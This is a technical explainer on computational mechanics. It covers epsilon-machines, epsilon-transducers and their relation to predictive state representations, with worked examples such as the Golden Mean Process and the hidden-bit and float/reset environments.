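# Extending computational mechanics from passive prediction to acting agents

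## What does computational mechanics explain, and why does it stop short of action?

Computational mechanics is a theory, developed mostly by physicists, of how to predict a random sequence of symbols as well as possible while remembering as little as possible. James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded it in the late 1980s. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, they named it by analogy with abstract automata, the idealised machines of theoretical computer science. It is unrelated to the branch of engineering of the same name, which simulates solids and fluids. Its central object is the epsilon-machine, the smallest model that predicts a given sequence optimally. Physicists have used epsilon-machines to describe disorder in crystals, and more recently researchers have used the theory to study neural networks.

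In all these uses, the observer only receives the sequence. Several researchers are now trying to extend this passive theory to systems that receive inputs, choose outputs and pursue goals, while keeping most of its definitions.

### Pasts that predict the same future

A process is a random sequence of symbols, defined by the probability of every finite string of symbols, called a word. The standard theory assumes that these probabilities stay the same over time and the sequence has no beginning or end.

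Someone who wanted to predict a process could store everything that has happened so far, but most of that record is usually waste. Call two pasts causally equivalent when they give the same probabilities for the future:

Pr(future | past 1) = Pr(future | past 2), for every possible future.

A causal state is a class of pasts that all give the same probabilities for the future. To make the best possible prediction, a forecaster needs to know only which class the past belongs to. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001), the main formal statement of the theory, uses "causal" to mean only that one sort of event regularly follows another, with some probability. The definition does not cover what would happen if somebody intervened.

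Each new symbol lengthens the past by one, and the process either stays in its current causal state or moves to another. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and, for each state and symbol, the probability of emitting that symbol and moving to the next state. It is unifilar, meaning that the current state and the emitted symbol determine the next state. This is because two pasts in the same causal state give the same probabilities for every future, including every future that begins with a 1. Once a 1 has arrived, they must still give the same probabilities for what follows, so both lead to the same next state.

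Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no other way of grouping pasts predicts better than the causal states. A summary of the past cannot hold more information about the future than the past itself, and the causal states keep all of it. They also proved that no grouping that predicts equally well needs less memory. Each class in such a grouping must lie within a single causal state, since a class that overlapped two would combine pasts with different forecasts. The grouping therefore makes every distinction the causal states make, and perhaps others that don't improve prediction. Any grouping that matches the causal states in both prediction and memory is identical to them, except on sets of pasts with probability zero.

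Computational mechanics summarizes a process with two numbers. Statistical complexity is the entropy, in bits, of the distribution over causal states, −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), and it measures how much memory optimal prediction needs. Entropy rate is the uncertainty, in bits per symbol, that remains about the next symbol when the whole past is known.

### A worked example: the Golden Mean Process

The Golden Mean Process is a random string of 0s and 1s that never has two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, it is always 1. The process is named after the golden ratio because the number of allowed strings grows with each added symbol by a factor that approaches that ratio as the strings get longer.

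Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. State A holds the pasts that end in 1, and state B those that end in 0. The process enters B only from A, and does so half the time, so the long-run probability of B is half that of A. Since the two must sum to 1, A has probability 2/3 and B has 1/3. The statistical complexity is then

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

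The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next symbol, with each state weighted by its probability. In A the next symbol is a fair coin toss, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, and in B it is certain, so the average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit. The closed formulas in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) give the same two values. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives 0.918 for the entropy rate too, which is a mistake, since the paper's own definition yields 2/3.

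A forecaster with no memory, who knew only that 1s turn up two thirds of the time, would face 0.918 bits of uncertainty at every step. Remembering the last symbol cuts this by about 0.25 bits, to 0.667. That reduction equals the excess entropy, the total information that the past of this process shares with its future. The forecaster therefore has to store 0.918 bits to use 0.25, and such gaps between the information stored and the information used are common.

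Minimality rules out models that remember more than they need for forecasting. If the forecaster of the same process also recorded whether the number of 1s since the last 0 was odd or even, the model would have three states, with probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 1/3. It would need 1.53 bits of memory, but its forecasts would be no better.

In the Even Process, 1s come only in blocks of even length, so a forecaster in the middle of a block must know whether the count so far is odd or even. Because the block may have begun arbitrarily long ago, no fixed window of recent symbols is enough to predict the process, but two causal states are.

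| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating 0101… | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Golden Mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The coin is as random as a binary process can be, yet predicting it takes no memory. Predicting the alternating sequence, which has no randomness, takes one bit of memory to track which symbol comes next. Statistical complexity therefore measures something other than disorder, as its inventors intended.

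### When the state is hidden

A hidden Markov model moves at random among a set of states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. Every epsilon-machine is a hidden Markov model whose state an observer can track from the symbols. In most hidden Markov models, the observer can only infer a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history so far. The usual term in computational mechanics is "mixed state".

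A machine has two hidden states, U and V. From U it always emits a 1, then stays in U or moves to V with equal probability. From V it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and moves to U, also with equal probability. This machine is not unifilar, because after it emits a 1 from U, the next state could be either U or V.

Over the long run the machine spends half its time in each state, so let an observer begin with a belief of 1/2 in U and 1/2 in V, and then see a 1. Bayes' rule tells the observer to add up the probability of every route that emits a 1, sorted by where the route ends:

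- ending in U: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 (start in U and stay);
- ending in V: 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 (start in U and move, or start in V and stay).

The total, 3/4, is the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing by it gives the new belief, 1/3 in U and 2/3 in V. A second 1 shifts the belief to 1/4 and 3/4, a third to 1/5 and 4/5, and every further 1 shifts it again. When a 0 arrives, the observer knows that the machine is in U.

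Each of these beliefs gives a different probability that the next symbol is 0 (1/3, then 3/8, then 2/5), so each is a separate causal state. The machine generates the process with two states, but predicting it optimally takes infinitely many. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who founded the research organisation Simplex to apply this theory to neural networks, stressed to Daniel Filan in episode 36 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the epsilon-machine is the smallest model for prediction, and that a model that only generates the data can be smaller. Riechers also argued that for neural networks, updating beliefs matters more than the epsilon-machine, partly because it makes sense even for sequences whose statistics change over time.

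### Adding decisions

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, the standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see the whole situation is the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). The decision-maker's actions influence a hidden state, which it sees only through observations, and it receives a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history.

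*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment whose hidden state is a single bit. One action resets the bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent sees a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability, say one in ten. The example has no reward, but a simple one would give the agent a point at every step when the bit is 1.

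If the agent re-tosses and reads a 1, it should believe with probability 0.9 that the bit is 1. If it then holds and reads another 1, the belief rises to about 0.99, and if it reads a 0 instead, the belief falls back to 0.5. A sensible policy is to hold while the belief is above one half and re-toss when it drops below. The agent uses the same Bayesian update as before, except that the update now also depends on its own action.

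### Where the passive theory stops

The original theory comes closest to action in Shalizi and Crutchfield's Control Theorem, under which fixing a process's causal state reduces the uncertainty about its next symbol by at most the process's statistical complexity. In the Golden Mean Process, the reduction is 0.25 bit and the statistical complexity is 0.918 bit. Shalizi and Crutchfield compare fixing the state to applying a controller once, after which the process runs as before. However, the model does not include whoever fixes the state, and a more predictable symbol is not necessarily a more desirable one.

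Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, go further by adding an agent that carries the epsilon-machine of its surroundings and updates its causal state with every symbol. They define the "degree of meaning" of an observation as −log₂ of the probability of the causal state to which it leads. In the Golden Mean Process, a 0 carries 1.585 bits of meaning and a 1 carries 0.585, and the average, weighted by the probabilities of the two states, is the statistical complexity. These values depend only on the probabilities of the causal states, so they would be the same whether the 0s stood for food, poison or nothing at all. Crutchfield and Jurgens write, "The agent only observes", and leave acting to later papers.

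A theory of agents would have to add inputs, outputs that change later inputs, and a standard of success.

When a system takes inputs, predicting its outputs requires specifying those inputs. For example, what a vending machine does next depends on which button someone presses. The theory therefore needs to replace the process with an interface, which gives the probabilities of output sequences given input sequences without describing the mechanism. Two pasts are then equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield built the smallest predictive model for this case, the epsilon-transducer. They treat an ordinary process as an interface that ignores its input.

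Feedback is a separate difficulty, because an agent's actions affect what it observes. In the hidden-bit example, an agent that re-tosses at every step sees a fair coin, with an entropy rate of 1 bit and nothing worth remembering. An agent that always holds soon works out what the bit is, and from then on sees a coin that lands on the same side nine times in ten, with an entropy rate of about 0.47 bit. The environment is the same in both cases, but an epsilon-machine built from either agent's observations describes the environment and the policy combined. A researcher with only that machine could not work out what the other agent would have seen.

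An epsilon-machine does not rank any future as better than another. It also keeps distinctions that a decision-maker could drop. Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.99 that the bit is 1 give different forecasts, so a perfect predictor must distinguish them, but the best action is the same for both.

### Who wants the extension

Crutchfield's group at the University of California, Davis, has extended the original theory, mainly through the epsilon-transducer. Fernando Rosas, Alexander Boyd, Manuel Baltieri, Nathaniel Virgo and their co-authors start from agents instead, and draw on reinforcement learning and control theory as well as physics.

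Some of the people interested in computational mechanics work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and Riechers told Filan that doing this as well as possible implies predicting the entire future as well as possible. This follows because the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the next-token probabilities along it. Computational mechanics thus gives researchers something definite to look for inside a trained network, namely belief states. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports finding them in a small network trained on a three-state hidden Markov model.

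Alignment researchers also care about what a system does and what it is trying to achieve, which the passive theory has no terms to describe. Baltieri and colleagues argue that much confusion comes from skipping an earlier question. Before asking whether a pattern of activity inside a network is a belief state, they write, one has to settle whether it is meant to be a state of the environment, the agent's own behaviour, or the interaction between the two. These can require different amounts of memory.

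## How does the epsilon-transducer add inputs to the theory?

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, called an interface a channel, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each output sequence for each input sequence. Telephone lines and vending machines are both channels. In the simplest channels, such as a line that flips one bit in ten, each output depends only on the current input and some noise, so predicting it takes no memory. Barnett and Crutchfield study channels in which earlier events still matter. They ask how much of the past a forecaster has to remember, which is the same question people ask about processes in computational mechanics.

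### Building the model

At each step t, the channel receives an input x and emits an output y. It follows the same rule at every step, so it does not matter when an experiment starts.

The channel must also not anticipate. Its outputs up to now may depend on inputs up to now, but not on inputs that have yet to arrive:

Pr(outputs up to t | all inputs, past and future) = Pr(outputs up to t | inputs up to t).

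A hearing aid meets this condition because it cannot use future sounds. A program that cleans up a finished recording may violate it, since it can use a later note to repair an earlier one. The condition allows the channel to run one step at a time.

The past of a channel is a joint past, a record of inputs and outputs together. Two joint pasts are causally equivalent when

Pr(future outputs | future inputs, past 1) = Pr(future outputs | future inputs, past 2)

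for every future output sequence and every future input sequence. The causal states of the channel are the classes of joint pasts that this relation produces. A single disagreement, under however odd an input, puts two pasts in different states. (Reinforcement-learning researchers call a question about the response to a particular input sequence a test, and build a whole theory on such questions.)

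The last ingredient is the set of transition probabilities. For each causal state s and input x, the model gives the probability of emitting y and moving to state s′:

Pr(y, s′ | s, x).

For a fixed state and input, the transition probabilities add up to 1 over all outputs and next states. The epsilon-transducer consists of the states and these probabilities. It contains no probabilities for the inputs, which come from outside. If the channel can receive only one input symbol, the input carries no information and the epsilon-transducer reduces to an epsilon-machine.

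### The delay channel

The delay channel emits, at each step, the input it received one step earlier. If someone feeds it 0, 1, 1, 0, its last three outputs are 0, 1, 1. A forecaster who knows the last input can predict the next output, and every output after that repeats an input the forecaster will be told about anyway. All joint pasts that end in the same input are therefore equivalent, and the channel has two causal states. Every transition has probability 1:

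| Causal state (last input) | New input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The passive theory measures a process's memory by its statistical complexity, the entropy of the distribution over its causal states. But how often the delay channel occupies each state depends on its input. With fair coin tosses as input, it spends half its time in each state and stores 1 bit. With a biased coin that lands on 1 two thirds of the time, it stores 0.918 bits, the same as the Golden Mean Process. With a constant input, it stays in one state and stores nothing. The mechanism is the same in all three cases, so a channel's statistical complexity is a function of its input rather than a single number.

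Barnett and Crutchfield also give measures that do not depend on a particular input. The channel complexity is the largest statistical complexity that any input process can produce (strictly, the least upper bound, since there may be no input that reaches it). It is at most log₂ of the number of causal states, which is a cruder measure. For the delay channel, both equal 1 bit, and fair-coin input reaches that value.

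The two measures can differ. Consider a channel that runs the Golden Mean Process when its input is 1 and emits a 1 whenever its input is 0. It has two causal states, one for pasts whose last output was 1 and one for pasts whose last output was 0, so log₂ of the number of states is 1 bit. The channel can enter the second state only from the first, with probability at most 1/2, so it spends at most a third of its steps there whatever the input. The channel complexity is therefore the entropy of a one-third to two-thirds split, which is 0.918 bits.

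### What the theorems say, and why they hold

Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the epsilon-transducer predicts as well as possible with the least memory needed to do so, and that no other grouping of pasts does both. *Computational Mechanics* proved the same for the epsilon-machine, and its reasoning carries over once the future inputs are the same on both sides of every comparison.

Inputs mainly change the argument for minimality. Two joint pasts now belong to different causal states if their responses differ under even one input sequence. A rival model that put both in one class would forecast wrongly for that sequence. Any rival that predicts as well as the causal states under every input must therefore keep each of its classes within a single causal state, so it stores at least as many bits, whatever the input process is.

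A rival model must work under every input because a model built for one particular input can be smaller than the epsilon-transducer. A forecaster who knew that a delay channel would receive only 0s could predict it with a memoryless, single-state model, but that model would fail once a 1 arrived. Researchers have since shown that every predictive model of an interface, including those with random internal states, can be reduced to the interface's epsilon-transducer.

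The epsilon-transducer is also unifilar: the current state, the input and the output together fix the next state. To see this, take two joint pasts in the same causal state and extend both with the same input x and output y. Write x′ and y′ for any later inputs and outputs. The probability of y′ after the extension is

Pr(y, y′ | x, x′, past) / Pr(y | x, past).

Because the two pasts are equivalent, the numerator is the same for both, and so is the denominator, which can leave out x′ because anticipation is ruled out. The extended pasts therefore lead to the same forecasts and belong to the same state.

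The idea is older than the 2015 paper. Shalizi's doctoral thesis, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, had already applied computational mechanics to systems with inputs. His notebook page *Transducers* (2004) describes the resulting models as optimal, minimal and built from joint data on inputs and outputs. Their states are minimal sufficient statistics, the smallest summaries of the data that keep everything relevant to the prediction, and an observer can update them recursively.

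*Transducers* also points to two precursors. One is the finite-state transducer of computer science, a machine with a limited number of internal states that turns one string of symbols into another. It has two equivalent versions, one whose output depends only on the state and one whose output also depends on the incoming symbol. The epsilon-transducer adds probabilities to the second. The other precursor comes from the philosophy of science. Wesley Salmon held that explaining an event involves sorting the circumstances into classes within which nothing further changes the event's probability. Shalizi remarks on his page that this is essentially the optimal model of a transducer without memory, although Salmon did not describe it that way. Barnett and Crutchfield presented their paper as the foundation for a larger study of channels with memory.

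### Remembering inputs, outputs, or both

A joint past contains two records, and Barnett and Crutchfield classify channels by which of them a forecaster needs.

In a feedforward channel, past inputs are enough to predict the output. The delay channel is the simplest example. Its past outputs would not be enough, because they don't reveal the most recent input.

In a feedback channel, a forecaster needs to remember only past outputs. Suppose the hidden-bit environment of the previous section gave perfectly accurate readings. Re-tossing would produce a random reading, and holding would repeat the last one. The forecaster would have to remember the last output, and a record of inputs could not replace it because the inputs do not determine how the toss came out.

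Forecasting some channels requires both the input and output records. One example is a lamp with a push button. At each step, the output reports whether the lamp was on before the step began, and an input of 1 then toggles it. To know whether the lamp is on now, a forecaster needs the last output and the input from the same step. The outputs alone omit the latest press, and the inputs alone don't show whether the lamp started on or off.

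One step of history is enough in each of these examples, but many channels need more, and some need an unlimited amount. The hidden bit with its original noisy readings needs an unlimited amount. Each reading of 1 since the last re-toss multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine, and each 0 divides them by nine. The forecast therefore depends on the lead of 1s over 0s since the last re-toss, which may have happened arbitrarily long ago. The forecaster must use the inputs to find the last re-toss and the outputs to count the lead. Every possible lead gives a different forecast, so this environment has infinitely many causal states even though it has only one hidden bit.

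Barnett and Crutchfield illustrate the same phenomenon with their Simple Nonunifilar Channel, which a finite machine generates but which takes infinitely many causal states to predict. Adding an input to the machine with hidden states U and V from the previous section shows why. An input of 1 runs that machine for one step as before, and an input of 0 sends it back to U while it emits a 1. If every input after a 0 is a 1 and the machine emits a 1 each time, the observer's belief shifts at every step, as it did without inputs, and each step leads to a separate causal state.

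Log₂ of the number of states is infinite here, so it is a poor measure of how much memory a forecaster needs. Under a constant input of 1, the statistical complexity is about 2.71 bits, because long runs of 1s are rare and the states they lead to add little to it. Under a constant input of 0, it is zero.

### The channel and the joint process

The epsilon-transducer describes how outputs respond to every possible input, without predicting the inputs themselves. An apparently simpler method is to record each input with its output as one compound symbol, treat the string of pairs as an ordinary process, and build its epsilon-machine. That epsilon-machine predicts the inputs as well as the outputs, and it covers only the inputs that actually occur.

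The two models can differ in size in either direction:

| Channel | Input | Memory used by the epsilon-transducer (bits) | Memory used by the joint process's epsilon-machine (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Fair coin | 1 | 1 |
| Delay | Even Process | 0.918 | 1.585 |
| Copy (output equals current input) | Golden Mean Process | 0 | 0.918 |
| Hidden bit with noisy readings | Re-toss at every step | 1 | 0 |

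When the Even Process drives the delay channel, the joint model must track the last input, which determines the next output. It must also track whether the current block of 1s has an odd or even count, which determines what inputs can come next. The joint model therefore has three equally likely states and needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of memory. The copying channel needs no memory, so all the memory in its joint model comes from the input.

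The hidden bit under constant re-tossing is the opposite case, where the epsilon-transducer makes a distinction that the joint process lacks. The joint process is, as before, a fair coin with nothing to remember. The epsilon-transducer still distinguishes a last reading of 1 from a last reading of 0, because they would lead to different forecasts if the agent stopped re-tossing and held. This agent never holds, so the difference never appears in the joint process.

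Anyone with the epsilon-transducer and a model of the inputs can compute the joint process. They can recover the epsilon-transducer from the joint process only if the inputs were varied enough.

### Inference and experimentation

Barnett and Crutchfield distinguish inference, in which a researcher works from whatever inputs and outputs have occurred, from experimentation, in which the researcher chooses the inputs. A researcher who only records passively cannot learn how the system responds to inputs that never occur.

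Suppose a researcher observes a device whose input happens to be the Golden Mean Process, which never has two 0s in a row. The device always repeats its previous input, so it looks like a delay channel. But it may be a channel that does this only until it receives two 0s in a row, then jams and emits only 1s. That channel has a third causal state, the jammed one. The two channels behave identically on this input, so more observations would not help the researcher tell them apart. An experimenter could distinguish them by sending two 0s in a row.

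An experimenter who chooses the inputs can still miss some of the device's behavior. If the inputs are fair-coin tosses, every finite sequence eventually appears, but a particular sequence of ten symbols begins at about one step in a thousand, and a particular sequence of thirty at about one in a billion. In practice, the experimenter would not find a fault that only thirty 0s in a row trigger, though enough tosses would reveal it.

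The definition also compares responses to different future inputs after the same past, but a single run supplies only one of those futures. To test the others, the experimenter waits until an equivalent past recurs. Once the device jams, it never returns to its earlier states, so further tests of those states require a fresh copy.

### Perception and action

Barnett and Crutchfield suggest perception-action cycles, in which an organism senses its surroundings, acts on them and senses the result, as a setting for their theory. One channel runs from actions to observations and another from observations to actions, so each channel's outputs are the other's inputs. The epsilon-transducer can describe either channel.

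When an agent's actions depend on its readings, the channel is harder to infer from the records. Suppose an agent reads the hidden bit accurately, holds after seeing a 1 and re-tosses after seeing a 0. The next action then reveals each reading exactly. If a researcher estimated the probability of a reading from all the inputs, including later ones, the reading would seem to depend on an action the agent had not yet taken, and the no-anticipation condition would fail.

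The next action reveals the reading only because the agent reacted to it. The condition describes how the environment responds to inputs chosen without regard to its outputs, and frequencies recorded inside a feedback loop do not measure that directly. Computing the probability of each reading from the earlier inputs and outputs and the current input, and from nothing later, corrects the problem. The recorded data then give the right response probabilities, at least for actions that the agent sometimes takes.

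Later work has treated the transducer as the standard way to represent the boundary between an agent and its environment. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) gives methods for breaking a large transducer into smaller ones, for a designer who wants a model of that boundary that predicts accurately and is also easy to analyse and control. For example, a two-step delay has four causal states, one for each pair of recent inputs, but two one-step delays in a row can replace it, each with two states. The paper also applies the method to the causal states of an AI system that performs inference tasks.

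The epsilon-transducer describes how the environment responds to actions but does not rank those responses, so it gives the agent no reason to act. After a re-toss and a noisy reading of 1, the epsilon-transducer of the hidden-bit environment gives a probability of 0.82 that the next reading will be 1 if the agent holds, and 0.5 if it re-tosses. An agent that wants 1s should hold and an agent that wants 0s should re-toss, but both would use the same epsilon-transducer. A transducer that describes the agent also leaves out what counts as success. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance*, choose transducers because they capture only a system's outward behaviour. To judge whether that behaviour is optimal, they have to couple the transducer to a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment with a criterion of success.

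## Are predictive state representations the same theory, reached from reinforcement learning?

An agent in a POMDP can track its belief state only if it has a list of the hidden states and their probabilities. Learning that list from data is hard because the usual algorithms often end at a poor model that no small adjustment improves. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed leaving out the hidden states. In a predictive state representation (PSR), a system's state is a list of probabilities, each for a particular outcome of some experiment on the system.

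Their paper builds on work by Herbert Jaeger and by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire, and cites nothing from computational mechanics. But a PSR and an epsilon-transducer of the same system distinguish exactly the same histories. They represent the state differently, so their sizes are measured differently, and a system with a PSR of size two can have an epsilon-transducer of infinite size.

### Tests and the system-dynamics matrix

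A test is a sequence of future actions paired with observations, such as "hold and read a 1, then hold and read another 1". It succeeds if the listed observations occur when someone takes the listed actions. The prediction for a test t after a history h is

p(t | h) = Pr(the observations in t | h, the actions in t).

The experimenter chooses the actions in a test. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) writes these actions after a double bar to separate them from events that someone only observed. The distinction matters for the same reason as in the previous section, where an agent's reactions made a reading seem to depend on a later action.

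Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, arranged all the predictions in one infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix, with a row for every history, a column for every test, and p(t | h) in each cell. They treat this matrix as the system itself rather than as a model of it. The row for the empty history contains the whole interface and determines every other row, because p(t | h) = p(ht) / p(h), where ht is the history followed by the test. Unlike the standard theory of epsilon-machines, this construction does not assume that the probabilities stay the same over time.

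Here is a small part of the matrix for the hidden-bit environment, in which readings are wrong one time in ten:

| History | Hold, read 1 | Hold, read 0 | Hold, read 1, hold, read 1 | Re-toss, read 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-toss, read 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Re-toss, read 1, hold, read 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Re-toss, read 1, hold, read 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Re-toss, read 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

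The column for any test, however long, is a weighted sum of the "hold, read 0" and "hold, read 1" columns. For example, the "re-toss, read 1" column is half their sum, and the "hold, read 1, hold, read 1" column is 0.91 times the "hold, read 1" column minus 0.09 times the "hold, read 0" column.

The linear dimension of a system is the rank of its matrix, the largest number of columns none of which is a weighted sum of the others. For the hidden bit it is 2. A set of core tests is a set of that many independent columns, and every other column is a weighted sum of them. The set is not unique, since "hold, read 1" and "re-toss, read 1" would also serve.

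### Updating the state

The state of a linear PSR is the list of predictions for its core tests, written p(Q | h). Each test t has a fixed list of weights m_t, so that

p(t | h) = p(Q | h) · m_t,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. After an action a and an observation o, the new prediction for a core test q is

p(q | h, a, o) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h) = (p(Q | h) · m_aoq) / (p(Q | h) · m_ao).

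The numerator is the probability that o follows a and q then succeeds. The denominator is the probability that o follows a. Both are predictions for tests, so the old state determines them, and the model needs only the weights and a starting list.

For the hidden bit, let x be the prediction for "hold, read 1", so that 1 − x is the prediction for "hold, read 0". The updates are:

- after holding and reading a 1, x becomes (0.91x − 0.09(1 − x)) / x, which simplifies to (x − 0.09) / x;
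- after holding and reading a 0, x becomes 0.09 / (1 − x);
- after re-tossing, x becomes 0.82 if the reading is 1 and 0.18 if it is 0.

If x starts at 0.5, one held reading of 1 raises it to 0.82 and another raises it to 0.89. A 0 straight after the first reading would have returned x to 0.5. A Bayesian observer tracking a belief about the bit would make the same forecasts, but the formulas do not refer to a bit.

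### The float/reset problem

Littman and colleagues illustrate the idea with five positions in a row. The action "float" (f) moves the system one position left or right with equal probability, but a move past either end leaves it in place. The action "reset" (r) moves it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the system was already in the rightmost position when reset was taken, and 0 otherwise.

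A forecaster therefore has only one uncertain event to predict, which is whether a reset would produce a 1. The probability depends on the number of floats since the last reset:

| Floats since the last reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a reset gives 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The probability keeps falling towards 0.2 after every second float. No fixed window of recent events is enough to predict this system, because the last reset may have happened before the window began.

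Singh and colleagues give a linear PSR with five core tests: r1, f0r1, f0f0r1, f0f0f0r1 and f0f0f0f0r1. Here r1 means "reset and see a 1", and f0 means "float and see a 0". Just after a reset, the predictions for these tests are [1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375].

Suppose the agent now floats. A float always produces a 0, so the new prediction for r1 is the old prediction for f0r1, and in the same way every entry moves one place to the left. Only the last entry needs a calculation. Writing p₁ to p₅ for the old entries, it is

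0.0625p₁ − 0.0625p₂ − 0.75p₃ + 0.75p₄ + p₅.

After a reset this comes to 0.0625 − 0.03125 − 0.375 + 0.28125 + 0.375 = 0.3125, which matches the series. (The 2001 paper uses a slightly different set of five tests and prints the weights for its last entry against the wrong tests, so its formula gives 0.344 where the correct value is 0.625.)

A PSR does not have to be linear. Littman and colleagues point out that r1 and f0r1 alone would be enough. Their predictions are always two neighbouring values in the series, such as 0.5 and 0.375, and each pair occurs only once, so a forecaster who knows the pair knows how many floats there have been. But no weighted sum gives the next pair, so the forecaster has to look it up in the series.

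Nonlinear updates can save far more than this. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k bits in which the agent sees only one bit and can rotate the ring either way or flip the visible bit. A linear PSR of the ring needs 2^k core tests, but a nonlinear one needs only k + 1. For 20 bits, that is about a million tests compared with 21.

### Linear dimension and hidden states

Littman and colleagues proved that a system with an n-state POMDP has a linear PSR with at most n tests. Their proof assigns each test a list of its probabilities of success from each of the n hidden states. It then finds the tests by starting with the empty test and building longer ones, adding an action and an observation at the front. It keeps a new test only if its list is not a weighted sum of the lists already kept. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, so the search ends with at most n tests, none longer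 than n steps.

Singh and colleagues derive the same bound from the matrix. Each row is an average of n rows, one for each hidden state, weighted by the agent's beliefs, so the matrix has rank at most n.

The converse fails. Jaeger had already developed a closely related family of models, observable operator models, and he found a system with linear dimension 3 that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. It usually goes by the name "probability clock". The following version works on the same principle. A device emits a's and b's, and after each b the probability that the next t symbols are all a's is

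(3 + cos t) / (4 × 2^t),

with t in radians. After a run of t a's, the probability of another a is then 0.44 for t = 0, followed by 0.36, 0.39, 0.58, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.47. The values keep swinging, with a period of 2π steps. Since 2π is not a ratio of whole numbers, they never repeat exactly.

Three numbers are enough to track this, because every prediction is a weighted sum of 1, cos t and sin t, divided by 3 + cos t. A finite hidden Markov model cannot track it, because during a long run of a's its forecasts either settle down or approach a cycle that lasts a whole number of steps. The PSR avoids this limit because its weights, unlike the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, may be negative, so its state can rotate. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) uses the same freedom to compress transducers, but the resulting memory states are harder to interpret.

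Without inputs, linear PSRs and observable operator models are equally powerful. With inputs, the learnable version of Jaeger's models is weaker, because all the tests that make up its state must use the same action sequence. Singh and colleagues give the example of a system that moves from a starting state to one of three others, reports which one, and then returns. On the way back, one action produces a distinctive observation only from state 1, and another does so only from state 2, so tests of the first action cannot distinguish states 2 and 3, and tests of the second cannot distinguish states 1 and 3. Longer tests don't help, because the system has already returned to its starting state. The epsilon-transducer avoids the problem by comparing pasts under every future input, and a PSR avoids it by mixing tests with different actions.

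### Causal states as points in a space of predictions

In the system-dynamics matrix, two joint pasts belong to the same causal state when their rows are identical. The probabilities of the core tests determine the whole row, so two joint pasts have the same PSR state exactly when they have the same causal state. Each causal state is a point in a space with one dimension per core test.

The epsilon-transducer has one state for each point, while the linear dimension is the number of axes in the space the points span. In the hidden-bit environment the points lie on a line. When 1s lead 0s by 0, 1, 2 and 3 readings, the points are at x = 0.5, 0.82, 0.890 and 0.899, and they approach 0.9 as the lead grows. When 0s lead, the points mirror these and approach 0.1. The epsilon-transducer therefore has infinitely many states, although the linear dimension is only 2.

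The linear dimension can also be smaller than the number of causal states when that number is finite. Suppose a device has a dial with three settings, and the most recent setting sets the probability that the next output is a 1 to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The device has three causal states. The row for the 0.5 setting is the average of the other two rows, so the linear dimension is 2.

| System | Hidden states in the smallest model | Causal states | Linear dimension |
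|---|---|---|---|
| Delay channel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dial with three settings | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden bit with noisy readings | 2 | infinite | 2 |
| Float/reset | 5 | infinite | 5 |
| Probability clock | no finite number | infinite | 3 |

A forecaster may need a lot of memory even when the linear dimension is small. After leads of five and six, the predictions for the hidden bit are 0.899986 and 0.899998. A forecaster who rounded both to 0.9 would lose almost nothing on the next reading. But if five 0s then arrived, the correct forecasts would be 0.5 after the lead of five and 0.82 after the lead of six. The PSR stores only one changing number here, but it must store that number very precisely. Statistical complexity measures memory in bits and depends on the input, whereas linear dimension depends only on the interface, so neither can replace the other.

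Several researchers noticed the connection between the two theories. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) made it a main theme and also brought in bisimulation, which merges model states that behave identically under every input. Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as part of the observation and prove that two histories in the same causal state are bisimilar, so an optimal policy for the causal states is also optimal for the full histories.

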